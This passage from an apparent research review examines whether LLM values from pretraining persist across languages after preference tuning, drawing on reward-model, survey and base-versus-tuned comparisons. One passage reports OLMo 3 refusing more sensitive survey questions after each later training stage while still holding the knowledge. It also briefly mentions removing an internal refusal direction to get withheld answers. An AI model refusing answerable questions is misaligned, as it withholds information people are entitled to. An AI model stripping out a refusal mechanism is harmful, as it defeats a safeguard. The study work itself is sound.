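where $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives a word and $q$ the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the result. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, and "Love" scored −0.39, lower than everything except a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger models are unlikely to lose the difference simply by being larger.

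The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the two models moved closer together early in training. Scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, and scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based model. But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained between the models at the end.

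In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, the gap tended to shrink as the data grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it. The choice between the two datasets made little difference. However, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

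This is good evidence that giving different models the same preference training does not make their values the same. Some of the difference may come from the developers' own post-training, because the controlled experiment started from instruction-tuned models, but the pretrained versions already differed in the same direction.

The comparison is between model families, so it supports the general claim that values from pretraining persist, but it doesn't show that a single model keeps its Hindi values while its English ones change. To test that, researchers could have one reward model rank opposing answers in English and Hindi, before and after training on English preference pairs. They would need to score whole answers, because tokenizers often split Hindi words into several tokens.

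The result also complicates the idea of a leftover value, because a stance that comes from pretraining may not come from the tuned model's own pretraining. If a developer tunes a Gemma model with a Llama-based reward model, for example, some of the values the Gemma model acquires may come from Llama's pretraining.

### Differences between languages in tuned models

Surveys of finished models still show large differences between languages. The 2026 version of *One Model, Many Morals* tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on moral dilemmas in six languages. For one dataset, speakers of each language had also judged the dilemmas. The table shows how well the models matched those judgments, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

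| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

If the models had learned local values from text in each language and kept them, one would expect a better match in Hindi and Arabic. The models' explanations didn't follow local values closely either. Qwen3.5 27B reasoned mostly from consequences in five of the languages and mostly from duties in Hindi. The Hindi result fits some earlier research on South Asian values, but in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the moral values that native speakers reported reliably predicted the models' choices.

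The researchers also searched the training data of OLMo 2 32B for passages that shared wording with the model's answers. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining data. For Russian answers, a much larger share came from later training stages, although one might expect the opposite if later training had little effect on the model's Russian answers. But shared wording doesn't show that a document caused an answer, and only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched.

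Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, with survey respondents around the world. Using the languages of the original surveys, they asked the model how justifiable 13 actions were, such as divorce and cheating on taxes. Its answers varied by language but generally matched opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries best. On topics such as abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers clustered around typical Western values in every language.

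Neither study compares a base model with its tuned version, so neither can show where a difference came from. The clustering around Western values could come from English preference tuning or from mostly English pretraining text.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) proposes a way to tell whether a model's values come from pretraining or post-training. The model's answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion if its values come from pretraining, and American opinion if they come from post-training, which is mostly in English. But answers that resemble American opinion don't rule out pretraining, because a model could learn American values from English pretraining text and express them in Danish before anyone tuned it.

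### Tests for three rival explanations

Poor comprehension could explain the low Hindi score in *One Model, Many Morals*. If two answers are equally common in a dataset, a model that always gives the same one gets an F1 of 0.33, almost exactly the models' average in Hindi. The score alone can't show whether the models applied different values in Hindi or failed to understand the questions.

Researchers can test whether a model understands a dilemma by varying the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately. If a model misreads Hindi dilemmas, its verdicts should change mainly when the dilemma switches to English. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* did this with 13 models in English and Chinese. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of the dilemma. So misreading is unlikely to be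 the main cause of the variation in Chinese, though it could be in a language that models know less well.

Translation errors are easier to rule out, by checking whether a difference persists when speakers of each language supply the judgments, as in the table above. English kept its lead there, and it also did slightly better than Chinese on dilemmas that were originally Chinese. However, some communities' judgments may be harder to predict than others', for example if Hindi speakers disagree more among themselves.

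A third possibility is that the languages had different SFT data. The SFT dataset for Tülu 2, which Ryan and colleagues examined, contained 33,091 examples in Spanish but only 71 in Bengali. More than 80% of its non-English examples came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Tülu 2 could therefore have learned its stances in Spanish by imitating ChatGPT, while there were hardly any SFT examples in Bengali to change its stances in that language.

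To test this, researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same SFT examples, leaving the Spanish ones in Spanish for one copy and translating them into English for the other. If the gap between Spanish and Bengali stances were smaller in the second copy, the SFT data would explain at least part of the gap in the first.

### Base and tuned versions in several languages

The most direct test of the argument is to ask a base model and its tuned versions the same questions in several languages. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *The Alignment Veto*. They put 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models, including versions of OLMo 3 from every training stage. They asked the questions in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish.

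Zahraei and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the national average, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the opposite end of the scale. Asking in the local language lowered the score by 0.050 on average, which is 0.15 points on a four-point scale. Nearly every model did worse, including those that specialise in Arabic. The researchers say they can't tell whether this reflects weaker language skills or weaker cultural understanding.

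The researchers also found that later training made models refuse more. On 29 sensitive questions, such as whether homosexuality is acceptable, OLMo 3 32B refused 9% of the time after SFT, 19% after DPO and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give became no less accurate. When models refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. These were slightly closer to the survey results (0.718) than the answers the models gave freely (0.690).

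Zahraei and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly blocks cultural knowledge without erasing it. The comparison of 0.718 with 0.690 is weak support, because the questions the models refused may have been easier to predict than the ones they answered. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that removed an internal direction controlling refusal, after which the models gave the answers they had been withholding. But many of the prompts asked the model to answer as someone of a given nationality, or to predict how such a person would answer. So the models may have retained knowledge of other people's opinions rather than stances of their own.

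The language penalty of 0.050 is an average over all 26 models, so it can't show whether preference tuning widened or narrowed the gap between languages. Bladon and Bent's comparison of base and chat models gives changes by language. On average, post-training as a whole changed the gap between Chinese and English only slightly, which fits the idea that gaps in the base models persist, but the gap widened considerably in some models and narrowed considerably in others.

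An older study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), asked moral questions in more languages, testing base and tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi in up to four. It found that the larger models were fairly consistent across translations. However, it compared base and tuned models only on consistency across paraphrases and related questions, and did not test whether tuning had changed the gap between languages.

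The base models were generally more consistent than the tuned ones. The tuned Llama 3 70B gave conflicting answers to different questions about euthanasia but not about women's rights, while its base model was about equally consistent on both. The base model may not have had firmer values, though, because Moore and colleagues measured consistency by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. A model that gave every option about the same probability would look consistent without having a stance.

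Researchers can measure a base model's stances from the probabilities it assigns to answer options. OLMo 3 has public versions from every training stage, so researchers could measure its stances this way in each language after pretraining, SFT and DPO, without further training. Because OLMo models learn mainly from English text, they would also have to test each version's comprehension of the questions.
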